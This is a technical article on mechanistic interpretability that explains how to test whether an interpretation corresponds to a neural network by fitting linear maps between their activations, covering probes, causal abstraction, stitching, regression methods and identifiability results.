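# Linear maps between two networks' activations as a test of whether an interpretation corresponds to a network

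## What it means for an interpretation to correspond to a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Anyone with a network's weights, the numbers set during training, can reproduce its arithmetic step by step, but to understand it a person needs a description short enough to follow. Researchers often propose such descriptions, for example that one network sorts a list before checking it for gaps, or that another keeps count of open brackets. Comparing outputs is not enough to check a description, because very different procedures can produce the same output for every input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a program that predicts the next tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. They still think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the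 game.

So the check has to examine the network's internal states. One way is to write the proposed description as a runnable system, record the internal states of both systems on the same inputs, and fit a linear map from one set of states to the other. If the map works, that is some evidence that the description corresponds to the network. But "works" can mean at least three things, some harder to satisfy than others.

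### Activations and probes

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a new one. The vector a layer computes for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute one activation per layer for each token.

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers share a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

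$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, Attn is attention, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. The stream at any depth is the sum of the input embedding (the vector that first stands for the token) and everything the layers have added since. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the computation unchanged, so there is no particular reason for any single coordinate to mean something by itself. A quantity of interest may lie along any direction, and reading it takes a weighted sum of coordinates, which a linear map computes.

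The usual starting point for this kind of reading is the linear probe of Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. At each layer $k$ of an image network they trained a linear classifier to predict the image's class:

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b).$$

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $W$ and $b$ belong to the probe alone. Training the probe leaves the network untouched, so Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers at many points in the model. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images was 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Later layers cannot contain information about the class that the image lacked. The falling error reflects form rather than amount: deeper in the network, what is there lies in an arrangement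 that a linear reader can use. (Some of the fall probably comes from the measurement. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the image, which left the first block's probe 256 numbers to work with and the last one's 2,048.)

They also fitted probes to an untrained network with random weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the error still fell from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore succeed on a quantity that training never taught the network to compute.

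### Writing an interpretation as a second system

A probe is trained to predict a label that a person has attached to the input. If the target is instead the internal state of another system, the probe becomes a translation map, a function fitted to turn one system's activations into the other's. To test an interpretation this way, meaning a proposed account of how the network computes its output, a researcher must be able to run the interpretation and record its states. There are several ways to make an interpretation runnable.

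The most literal way to make a network correspond to an interpretation is to write the interpretation as a program and compile it into the network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles programs in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror attention and MLP layers, into transformer weights. Its running example computes, at each position of a string, the fraction of previous tokens that are "x". An MLP layer first sets a variable, is_x, to 1 on every "x" and 0 elsewhere, so the string "xacx" gives 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention layer then averages those values into a second variable, frac_prevs. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Every variable keeps its own orthogonal subspace throughout the network, so the program's state can be read from known coordinates.

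Trained networks are less tidy than compiled ones, and Lindner and colleagues concede that their compiled models are not necessarily realistic. When they trained a linear projection to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, the compressed models dropped features that the task did not need. A trained network might likewise reproduce a program's output but lack some of the program's states.

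A causal model is a set of named variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others, and it needs no weights. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of hierarchical equality, a task where the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, $Y_1$ for whether the first pair matches and $Y_2$ for whether the second does, and an output $Z$ that is True when $Y_1 = Y_2$. For the input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, $Y_1$ is True, $Y_2$ is False and $Z$ is False. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer carry $Y_1$ and the next four carry $Y_2$. They note that when a network has learned the task from examples instead, looking at its weights gives no clue whether it runs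 this algorithm.

The second system can also be another trained network, chosen because it is easier to study. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which training forces most weights to zero. A circuit, the part of a network that suffices for one behaviour, is roughly 16 times smaller in such a model than in a dense one (an ordinary network without that constraint) of comparable loss. A smaller circuit is not necessarily understood, however. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports an automated search for descriptions of single weights. Among nonzero weights with a high impact on the loss, the search found interpretable descriptions for up to 20–30% in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones.

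The second system can also be a smaller network that somebody has already analysed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) suggests this as a way to reduce the work of analysing large models. For example, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are language models from the same family, with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. If both complete a certain kind of sentence by the same method, an explanation of how the smaller model does this also applies to the larger one.

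Every state in a program or causal model has a meaning because someone assigned it one. The states of a sparse or small network still have to be interpreted, so a successful translation into such a network only provides something easier to interpret.

### The commuting condition

Say that the network gets from an activation $h$ to a later one by a step $F$, which may span one layer or several, and that the interpretation gets from a state $s$ to its next state $s'$ by a step $G$. Let $T$ translate activations into states at the first point, and $T'$ at the second. The two systems correspond over this stretch if

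$$T'(F(h)) = G(T(h)).$$

Translating a state and then taking the interpretation's step gives the same result as taking the network's step and then translating, so the two routes commute. In the hand-built equality network, $h$ is the first hidden layer. The first route uses $T$ to compute $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ from the eight neurons, and the algorithm then compares them. The second route runs the network to its two output neurons, and $T'$ determines which is larger. Both routes must give the same truth value.

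A linear $T$ has the form $T(h) = Ah + b$, where a researcher fits the matrix $A$ and the constant vector $b$ to recorded pairs of states.

Satisfying the equation does not show that $T$ and $T'$ translate anything. If $G$ sends zero to zero, maps that send every activation to zero satisfy it. We can rule out such maps by requiring $T(h)$ to equal the state $s$ that the interpretation reaches on the same input, and $T'$ to recover the next state $s'$ in the same way. But the equation then holds automatically on ordinary inputs, because its left side is $s'$, its right side is $G(s)$, and $G$ is the interpretation's own step from $s$ to $s'$. So if both maps recover these states exactly, the equation adds a constraint only on activations that no ordinary input produces, such as those an experimenter makes by altering part of a state.

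Causal abstraction is the theory built around that case. Its idea in one line is that a simple model is a faithful account of a complicated one if changing the complicated one and translating the outcome gives the same result as making the translated change in the simple one. Geiger and colleagues write

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(I)}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the network, $\mathcal{M}^*$ the interpretation and $I$ an intervention. Solve gives the values that all of a system's variables take under the intervention, $\tau$ translates those values and $\omega$ translates the intervention. They also require $\tau$ to reach every state of the interpretation, which excludes the all-zero map. The intervention that matters most in practice is the interchange intervention: replace part of a system's internal state with the value it takes on another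 input, then observe the output.

### Three claims of rising strength

Saying that an interpretation corresponds to a network may mean only that a map can recover the interpretation's states from the network's activations. The test is to fit the map on some inputs and measure its predictions on others. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues imagine an activation with two parts, where the first contains the quantity of interest but the rest of the network depends only on the second. They think this could easily happen in practice, because linear maps between large spaces are powerful enough that some map will pick out a simple fact the network never uses. Barez and colleagues likewise class probing as correlational evidence unless interventions back it up.

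A stronger claim is that translated states can replace the originals. Stitching tests this by running one system up to some point, translating its state, and letting the other system finish. Passing the network's activations to the interpretation adds fairly little to a good recovery score, since a correct algorithm given the correct states will produce the correct answer, but it does show whether small translation errors matter. Stitching in the other direction tells us more, because the network has to finish from an activation rebuilt from the interpretation's states, without whatever the interpretation leaves out.

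Interchange interventions test the strongest of the three claims, that changing a state in one system has the predicted effect in the other. For the earlier input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the algorithm's answer is False. If we replace $Y_1$ with its value on square, triangle, triangle, triangle, which is False, then $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ agree and the answer flips to True. If the matching change to part of the network's activation also flips the network's answer, that part apparently plays the same role as $Y_1$.

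These tests can disagree about the same network. Suppose that one layer's activation contains $Y_1$, $Y_2$ and the answer $Z$, and that the later layers use only $Z$. A linear map recovers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ without error, and the algorithm answers correctly when given those values. But overwriting $Y_1$ in the network doesn't change its output, even when the same change would flip the algorithm's answer. A false account of how the later layers reach the answer would therefore pass both the recovery test and the test of stitching from the network into the algorithm.

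The result of stitching the other way would depend on which functions are allowed as maps. To rebuild the activation from $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the map has to compute $Z$. No linear map can do this, because whether two truth values are equal is not a linear function of them. A small neural network could compute $Z$, so the false account would pass again if such a network were allowed as the map.

Passing the interchange test does not guarantee that a network implements the proposed algorithm either. Sun and Toneva treat alignment with the algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. They also cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that the relation between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many, so more than one account may fit the same network.

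### A definition that builds in the restrictions

People use the phrase "world model" loosely, for some internal picture of whatever produces a network's data. Li and colleagues tried to turn it into something that an experiment can check, and their definition shows how a restricted map and an intervention fit together. Let $\alpha$ be the process that turns the state of the world $W$ into input data. Let $f_1$ be the first part of the network, which produces an activation, and $f_2$ the rest, which produces the output. A world model is a space $M$ of simplified world states, together with a function $\varphi_1$ from the world to $M$ and a function $g$ from activations to $M$, such that

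$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

In words, simplifying the world directly gives the same result as observing it, running the first part of the network and applying $g$. The researcher must choose both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ from classes of simple functions fixed beforehand, usually linear functions for $g$. Without that rule, anyone could pick an arbitrary function of the activation and call its output a model. A very complicated $g$ would also show only that the input contained enough information and that $f_1$ had not destroyed it.

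Further conditions rule out cases where the recovery is real but unsurprising. Li and colleagues call a world model learned only if no comparably simple function of the raw input yields it. Simple counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear model of things like gender and the relation of countries to capitals, so finding geography in a language model's activations does not by itself show that the network computed it. They call a world model emergent if no simple function of the output yields it either, which excludes cases such as finding sentiment in a network trained to classify sentiment.

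A network can satisfy the conditions so far without using the world model, so there is also a causal condition. It requires that a function $\varphi_2$ of the world model alone predict some aspect of the output, which a function $h$ reads off: $h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. Here $g$ reads one coordinate. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters held the neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one. This world model is causal but incomplete, since sentiment does not determine the next character. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete one inside ChatGPT, though they think it may be possible for synthetic tasks such as modular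 addition.

The definition covers states and deliberately leaves out how one state of the world leads to the next. An interpretation, as used here, must also specify these transitions, because its steps are part of the claim about the network. Exact equality is also too strict a requirement for a trained network, and Li and colleagues treat an approximate match as evidence for a model that explains part of the behaviour. Their example is a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal model of the board but still relies on various brittle heuristics.

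To cut a transformer into two halves that compose properly, the researcher has to take the activations of all tokens at one layer, after the addition to the residual stream. Otherwise, information will bypass the cut. Even then, several layers may read and write the same quantity, and an effective intervention may have to change it at more than one of them. A failed intervention at a single layer is therefore fairly weak evidence against an interpretation.

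## Pairing activations and fitting the linear map

The fit starts from two matrices recorded on the same inputs. Each row of $X$ is an activation of the network, and the same row of $Z$ is the interpretation's state for that input (and that token, where there are tokens). The translation map is a matrix $W$ that brings $XW$ as close as possible to $Z$. Choosing which rows to pair takes more care than computing $W$, and a poor choice can make an interpretation look better or worse than it is.

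A toy network makes the arithmetic easy to check. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each $-1$ or $+1$. The network's activation is $(a+b,\ a-b)$ and the interpretation's state is $(a, b)$, so over the four possible inputs

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 0 & -2 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither coordinate of the activation equals $a$ or $b$, but half their sum is $a$ and half their difference is $b$.

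### Layers and normalisation

A program or causal model has steps but no layers, so the researcher can fit one map per layer and look for the layers where each state is recoverable. Because layers add to the residual stream, a state often stays recoverable in layers after the one that computed it. The first layer where the map succeeds is therefore more informative about where the state is computed than the layer where it succeeds best. States should also become recoverable in the order the algorithm computes them. If an algorithm computes its answer from $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, but the network's answer is recoverable several layers before $Y_1$ is, the network probably works in some other way.

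When the interpretation is itself a network, a simple way to pair its layers with the other network's is by relative depth, which matches layers the same fraction of the way up. Another is terminal pairing, which counts back from the last layer. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead fixed a layer in the smaller of two language models and chose the layer of the larger one with the highest SVCCA score. SVCCA measures how strongly linear combinations of the two sets of activations correlate after low-variance directions are removed. This method paired layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, which has 24. Relative depth would have given layer 12.

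Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, compared such rules over the 42 ordered pairs of seven language models. One of their scores is how often the real activation nearest to a translated one is the correct match. For models of similar size, relative depth scored 73% and terminal pairing 72%. Their method, which builds each target layer from a learned mixture of source layers, scored 83%, and the mixtures typically drew on a band of neighbouring layers. Keeping only the most heavily weighted layer of each mixture lowered the score sharply, but the map was trained on full mixtures, so the ten-point gap to relative depth is probably the fairer comparison. The method is also nonlinear, because the mixture varies with the input and then passes through a small neural network.

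Mapping between a single pair of layers has two advantages that this score does not measure. It can show where a state arises, which a map that mixes several layers cannot, and it allows stitching, which needs a single point at which to join the networks.

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted linear maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B at several depths. They sent the translated activations through the other model's output head (the matrix that turns a final activation into next-token scores) and tested the result on 100 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was zero at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth. At the last layer it was 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% the other way. The zeros do not show that the middle layers fail to match, because training fits an output head only to final activations, and it often produces nonsense even from its own model's middle-layer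 activations.

The researcher also has to choose between recording the residual stream itself and recording the rescaled copy that the next layer reads. Many transformers rescale with RMSNorm, which turns each coordinate $x_i$ into $g_i x_i / \mathrm{rms}(x)$, where $\mathrm{rms}(x)$ is the root mean square of the vector's coordinates. A linear map can absorb the fixed weights $g_i$ but cannot reproduce the division exactly, because the divisor differs from token to token. Chen and colleagues recorded the raw stream. Gorbett and Jana tried both at the last layer, got identical accuracies in both directions, and conclude that the map absorbs the normalisation without losing accuracy. However, the two recordings may have been the same vectors, because Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common tool for running these models, returns the last hidden state of Llama and Qwen models already normalised.

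### Matching tokens

If two models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, their rows match one to one. With different tokenizers, "1989" may be a single token in one model and "198" plus "9" in the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a greedy procedure that widens the window on the side with less text until both windows spell the same string, then keeps the activation at the last token of each. In this example, it pairs "1989" with "9", so both activations follow the same text. The procedure aligned 992 of 1,000 text samples for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and six of the eight failures involved special characters such as curly quotation marks or box-drawing symbols.

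Gorbett and Jana match each token of the target model to the first source token that ends at the same character or later. This rule pairs the target token "198" with the source token "1989", so the source activation already reflects a digit that the target model has not reached. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a third method, which cuts the text only at boundaries that both tokenizers share and averages the activations within each piece. For image models with different grids of patches, it resamples one grid to the size of the other. Averages are fine for comparing when neurons are active, but they are poor targets for stitching because a network never computes the averaged vector.

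Sudakov and colleagues avoid the problem by recording only the final token of each prompt, though this leaves them with one row per prompt.

A few unusually long activation vectors can distort the fit. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports vectors in a Qwen model up to ten times longer than the median, especially at the first token. Because least squares adds up squared errors, a 5% error on a vector ten times the median length counts as much as a 5% error on 100 vectors of median length. The paper excludes any vector more than twice as long as the median of its batch. Chen and colleagues masked all special tokens.

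### Inputs, sample size and the test set

The fitting inputs limit which relations the map can learn. Suppose a researcher fits the toy map only on inputs where $a = b$. The first coordinate is then $2a$ and the second is always 0, so half the first coordinate recovers both $a$ and $b$. On the other two inputs the first coordinate is 0, so the map predicts 0 for both $a$ and $b$. R², the share of the target's variance that the map predicts, falls from 1 to 0. Variables often coincide like this in ordinary text, so the fitting inputs should include cases where the interpretation's states vary independently.

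Gorbett and Jana tested how much the choice of text matters. They used models that turn a whole passage into one vector, fitted maps on Wikipedia and film reviews, and then ran the target model's classifier on translated vectors from other datasets. On news topics, the classifier was right 71–86% of the time, compared with 92–93% on the target model's own vectors. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, accuracy fell further, from 95–97% to 58–66%. They conclude that the relation between two models is largely independent of the task, which is hard to reconcile with the TREC result.

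The number of rows must be large compared with the width of the activation. With $n$ rows and $d$ coordinates, least squares will fit an unrelated target with an R² of about $d/n$ on the rows used for fitting, which is 0.41 for 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 tokens. On new rows, estimation error multiplies the unexplained variance by about $n/(n-d)$, provided the rows are independent and roughly Gaussian. So $n = 2d$ doubles it and $n = 10d$ adds 11%. Ten rows per coordinate is a reasonable minimum, but tokens from the same document resemble each other, so a thousand of them give less information than a thousand independent rows.

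Gorbett and Jana's depth comparison used far more token pairs (about 1.55 million) than activation coordinates (at most 4,096). They report a residual near $10^{-12}$ at every depth. A linear map cannot fit that many points exactly unless one model's activations are an exact linear function of the other's, so the residual more likely reflects the solver's numerical precision than the quality of the map's fit.

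Sudakov and colleagues, by contrast, had at most 1,030 prompts for fitting, fewer than the number of coordinates in any of their models. One of their baselines fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers at equal relative depth. For models of similar size, it found the right activation 54% of the time. With the same pairing, a single partly nonlinear map shared by all layers did so 73% of the time. The shared map was fitted on rows from every layer, so a lack of data for the separate regressions probably explains part of the gap.

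Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the researcher should split fitting data from test data by document. The researcher should also use a third set to choose the layer or the penalty strength, because the best of thirty layers on the test data will look better than it is, partly by luck. Chen and colleagues fitted on 180,000 samples of web text and tested on the next 1,000.

### Ridge regression and rotations

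Ridge regression looks for the $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert XW - Z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where the double bars with a square mean the sum of squared entries. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $X^\top(XW - Z) + \lambda W = 0$, and therefore

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Z.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. For the toy network,

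$$X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top Z = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column of $W$ gives $0.5(a+b) + 0.5(a-b) = a$ and the second gives $b$, both exactly. Setting $\lambda = 2$ changes the divisor from 8 to 10, which shrinks the weights to $\pm 0.4$. The map then predicts $0.8a$ and $0.8b$, and R² falls to $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$.

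In this example, the penalty only makes the fit worse, because the data has no noise and enough rows. With noisy activations and few rows per coordinate, it stops the map from relying on large weights that happen to fit the sample. The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the number of rows, since $X^\top X$ grows with it. If each toy input appears four times, the same $\lambda = 2$ shrinks the weights only to 0.47. Gorbett and Jana use $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ with over a million rows, which is close to no penalty.

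A stricter choice is to allow only rotations, which preserve all lengths and angles. Since $\lVert XR \rVert = \lVert X \rVert$ for a rotation $R$, the error $\lVert XR - Z \rVert^2$ is smallest when the trace (the sum of diagonal entries) of $R^\top X^\top Z$ is largest. The singular value decomposition $X^\top Z = U \Sigma V^\top$ splits this matrix into two rotations and a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers. Substituting it turns the trace into that of $(V^\top R^\top U)\Sigma$. The bracket is itself a rotation, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when the bracket is the identity. That gives

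$$R = U V^\top.$$

For the toy network, $R$ has entries $\pm 1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71. It gives the right directions but returns $1.41a$ and $1.41b$ instead of $a$ and $b$, because the network's activations are longer than the interpretation's states by that factor, and R² is 0.83. Allowing one overall scale factor makes the fit exact again. This $R$ also contains a reflection, which the formula permits, though people usually still call the result a rotation. If the two systems differ in width, the researcher has to pad the narrower one with zeros before fitting a rotation.

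### Centring, scale, rank and sparsity

Activations rarely average to zero, so the map usually needs a constant term. If the toy network's first coordinate were $a+b+3$, least squares without a constant would reach an R² of only 0.59. To include one, the researcher subtracts each column's mean from $X$ and $Z$, fits $W$ to the centred data, and sets the constant to $\bar z - \bar x W$, where the bars denote the means over the fitting rows. The researcher must use those same means to centre the test rows.

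The scale of a coordinate doesn't affect how well ordinary least squares fits, because the weights can compensate, but it does affect ridge regression. Suppose the toy network stores its second coordinate as $(a-b)/10$. No information is lost, but using the coordinate now takes weights ten times larger, which ridge regression penalises. With $\lambda = 2$, the map barely uses that coordinate, and R² falls from 0.96 to 0.52. Fitted rotations also favour the directions with the largest variance. Giving every coordinate the same variance before fitting can help, but it can also inflate coordinates that are mostly noise, so it is useful to compare the results with and without this step.

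The rank of $W$, the number of independent directions it can transmit, cannot exceed the width of the narrower system. If the toy network kept only $a+b$, the best linear guess for both $a$ and $b$ would be $(a+b)/2$, with an R² of 0.5 for each. A researcher may restrict the rank on purpose, to see how few directions are enough.

A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, instead of their squares, sets many of them to exactly zero. Each state of the interpretation then depends on only a few coordinates of the network, which makes the map easier to read but assumes that single coordinates mean something. In the toy network, a map limited to one coordinate per state gets an R² of 0.5, although the full map is perfect. Sparse maps suit individual neurons or weight-sparse networks better than a residual stream. The states themselves can also be sparse. If a state is nonzero on one token in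 a thousand, 100,000 tokens contain only about a hundred examples of it, and a map that ignores the state still has a small average error.

### Fitting in both directions

A map from $X$ to $Z$ tests whether the interpretation's states can be recovered from the network, while a map from $Z$ to $X$ measures how much of the network's activation the interpretation accounts for. If the toy interpretation contained only $a$, the forward map would recover it perfectly, but the reverse map would predict each network coordinate with an R² of 0.5, since half its variance comes from $b$. A low reverse score means that an activation rebuilt from the interpretation will lack much of the original, but it does not refute an interpretation that covers only part of what a network does.

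With noisy data, the two separately fitted maps are generally not each other's inverses. Chen and colleagues therefore train a forward map $W$ and a reverse map $V$ together. Leaving out the constant terms, their objective is the average of

$$\lVert XW - Z \rVert^2 + \lVert ZV - X \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert XWV - X \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert ZVW - Z \rVert^2,$$

with each term averaged separately over its entries. The last two terms penalise round trips that do not return to the start. The rank limit still shows in their results. Translating activations of Gemma-2-2B into the wider Gemma-2-9B and back raised the smaller model's next-token loss by less than 1%. The round trip from the 9B model through the 2B model raised the larger model's loss by 13%.

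### Reading an image encoder through CLIP

Researchers commonly fitted maps like these between image networks before applying them to language models. In *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2020) used 1.3 million training images to fit ridge maps in both directions between ten image classifiers, with widths from 1,024 to 4,320. They then ran one network's classifier on activations translated from another, the source network. The median change in accuracy on unseen images, relative to the source network's own accuracy, was −1.9%, and the worst was −11.6%.

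*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to describe an image network's activations in words. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The paper takes an image encoder with no such link to language and fits a linear layer, with a constant term, from its activations to those of CLIP's image encoder on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "red food" into a vector, and the angle between that vector and an image's mapped activations measures how well the phrase fits the image.

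The encoders had roughly 25 million parameters each and were trained only on ImageNet. On a task with 17 broad categories, encoders trained without labels reached 85% accuracy using only the category names as descriptions. In another test, a linear classifier using only each image's similarities to 28 attribute phrases sorted images into ten classes with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a classifier given the true attributes. Accuracy at reading digits was only slightly better than chance, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the features that distinguish digits are of little use to encoders trained on ImageNet.

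R² was above 0.6 for many pairs of models, which can leave up to 40% of the variance unpredicted, so much of the information the map loses apparently matters little for classification. Mapping from a narrow space into a wider one worked worse, as the rank limit would suggest. A random fifth of the ImageNet images was roughly enough to fit the map, as were the images from a third of the classes. Moayeri and colleagues also trained the map directly for ImageNet classification, a case of task loss matching. This gained about 5 points on related tasks and lost about 11 on unrelated ones, which suggests that such a map preserves only the information useful for its task.

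These results support the weakest of the three claims about correspondence, that a map can recover the states. An image may score high on "in a tree" even if the encoder does not represent that concept, because the encoder represents birds and leaves and the map has learned that CLIP gives such images a similar vector.

Later work transfers probes between language models in much the same way. Chen and colleagues took a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied it to translated activations of Pythia-160M. Averaged over eight datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Sudakov and colleagues transferred a probe that detects false answers to trivia questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate linear regressions for each layer scored about 0.6, and the learned mixture of layers scored 0.66–0.69. The plain linear map may have done so much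 better for Chen and colleagues because they had more data (up to 92 million tokens, compared with about a thousand prompts) or because their two models came from the same family, while Sudakov and colleagues used mostly unrelated models.

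## Whether one network's activations should be linearly recoverable from another's

When a linear map fails to recover an interpretation's states, the interpretation may be wrong, or the network may store those states in a form that no linear map can read. Anyone who counts the failure as evidence against the interpretation assumes that the second case is rare.

More exactly, let $h(x)$ be the network's activation on input $x$ and $s(x)$ the interpretation's state. The assumption is that if the two systems correspond, then some matrix $A$ and constant vector $c$ give

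$$s(x) \approx A\,h(x) + c$$

on all inputs of the relevant kind, including ones that nobody used for fitting. The assumption runs in one direction only, since a network can carry information that it never uses. Researchers have proved versions of the assumption for some kinds of network, and simple counterexamples exist for others.

### Networks that differ by a change of basis

The easiest case is a network and a copy of it with rotated activations and weights adjusted to match. Any other invertible matrix $Q$ also works if the weights applied to the activation are multiplied by $Q^{-1}$ to compensate. A linear map then recovers either network's activation exactly from the other's, even though comparing them neuron by neuron might show nothing in common. In a transformer with RMSNorm, $Q$ has to be a rotation, because other matrices would change the length that RMSNorm divides by.

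Neurons inside an MLP have less freedom because the common activation function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero one coordinate at a time, so mixing coordinates beforehand generally changes the result. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) gives conditions under which two networks with the same architecture, generic weights and exactly the same output on every input can differ only in the order of their neurons and a positive scale factor for each neuron. Both differences are linear, so the two networks' hidden layers are linearly related. "Generic" excludes special arrangements such as two identical neurons, where the outgoing weight could be split between them in any proportion without changing the output.

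### Identical outputs and the last layer

Separately trained networks are not rotated copies of one another, and they may differ in architecture. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that their final activations must nevertheless be linearly related if their output probabilities agree. The theorem covers models of the form

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))},$$

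which include most language models and image classifiers. Here $f(x)$ is the last activation, a vector of $M$ numbers, and $g(y)$ is the output head's vector for token or class $y$.

The proof is short. For any two tokens $y_A$ and $y_B$, the denominators cancel in the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p(y_A \mid x)}{p(y_B \mid x)} = (g(y_A) - g(y_B))^\top f(x).$$

Two models with the same probabilities agree on the left side, so they agree on the right side too. Now take $M$ pairs of tokens and make the difference vectors $g(y_A) - g(y_B)$ the columns of a matrix, $L$ for one model and $L'$ for the other. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and therefore

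$$f(x) = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top f'(x).$$

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on $x$, so a single linear map works for every input.

The last step needs $L$ and $L'$ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. This requires at least $M+1$ tokens whose vectors differ in $M$ independent directions. GPT-2 meets the condition easily because it has about 50,000 tokens and its activations have far fewer dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and a final layer of 512 numbers cannot meet it.

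Roeder and colleagues tested whether something like this happens in practice by running about 2,000 sentences through the four sizes of GPT-2 and comparing every pair of models with SVCCA. The last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models, because they differ in width and in their predictions, but the result suggests that its conclusion holds approximately under looser conditions. It also suggests that linear relations are weakest in the middle layers, which are the layers most interpretations describe.

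### Outputs that are only close

No two separately trained models have identical outputs, so it matters whether nearly identical outputs are enough to make one model's activations linearly recoverable from the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they are not enough when closeness is measured by KL divergence, the average difference in log-probability between two models, weighted by the probabilities that one of them assigns. Standard training in effect minimises this divergence.

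Their counterexample starts from a model whose output vectors $g(y)$ all have length $\rho$. A second model has the same output vectors but assigns them to the labels in a different order, and it moves each activation to keep the same angle between the activation and its label's vector. When $\rho$ is large, both models give almost all the probability to the same label on every input, so their probabilities nearly agree. But the labels' vectors are arranged differently in the two models, and no linear map can undo the difference. As $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear functions of each other, never exceeded 0.001.

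Something similar happened with two image classifiers that differed only in their training run. In one, the truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters, and in the other it lay between the automobile and horse clusters. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the constructed example, because the KL divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1 and Nielsen and colleagues had limited the final layer to two dimensions. In synthetic tests with 4 to 18 classes, wider networks learned more similar activations.

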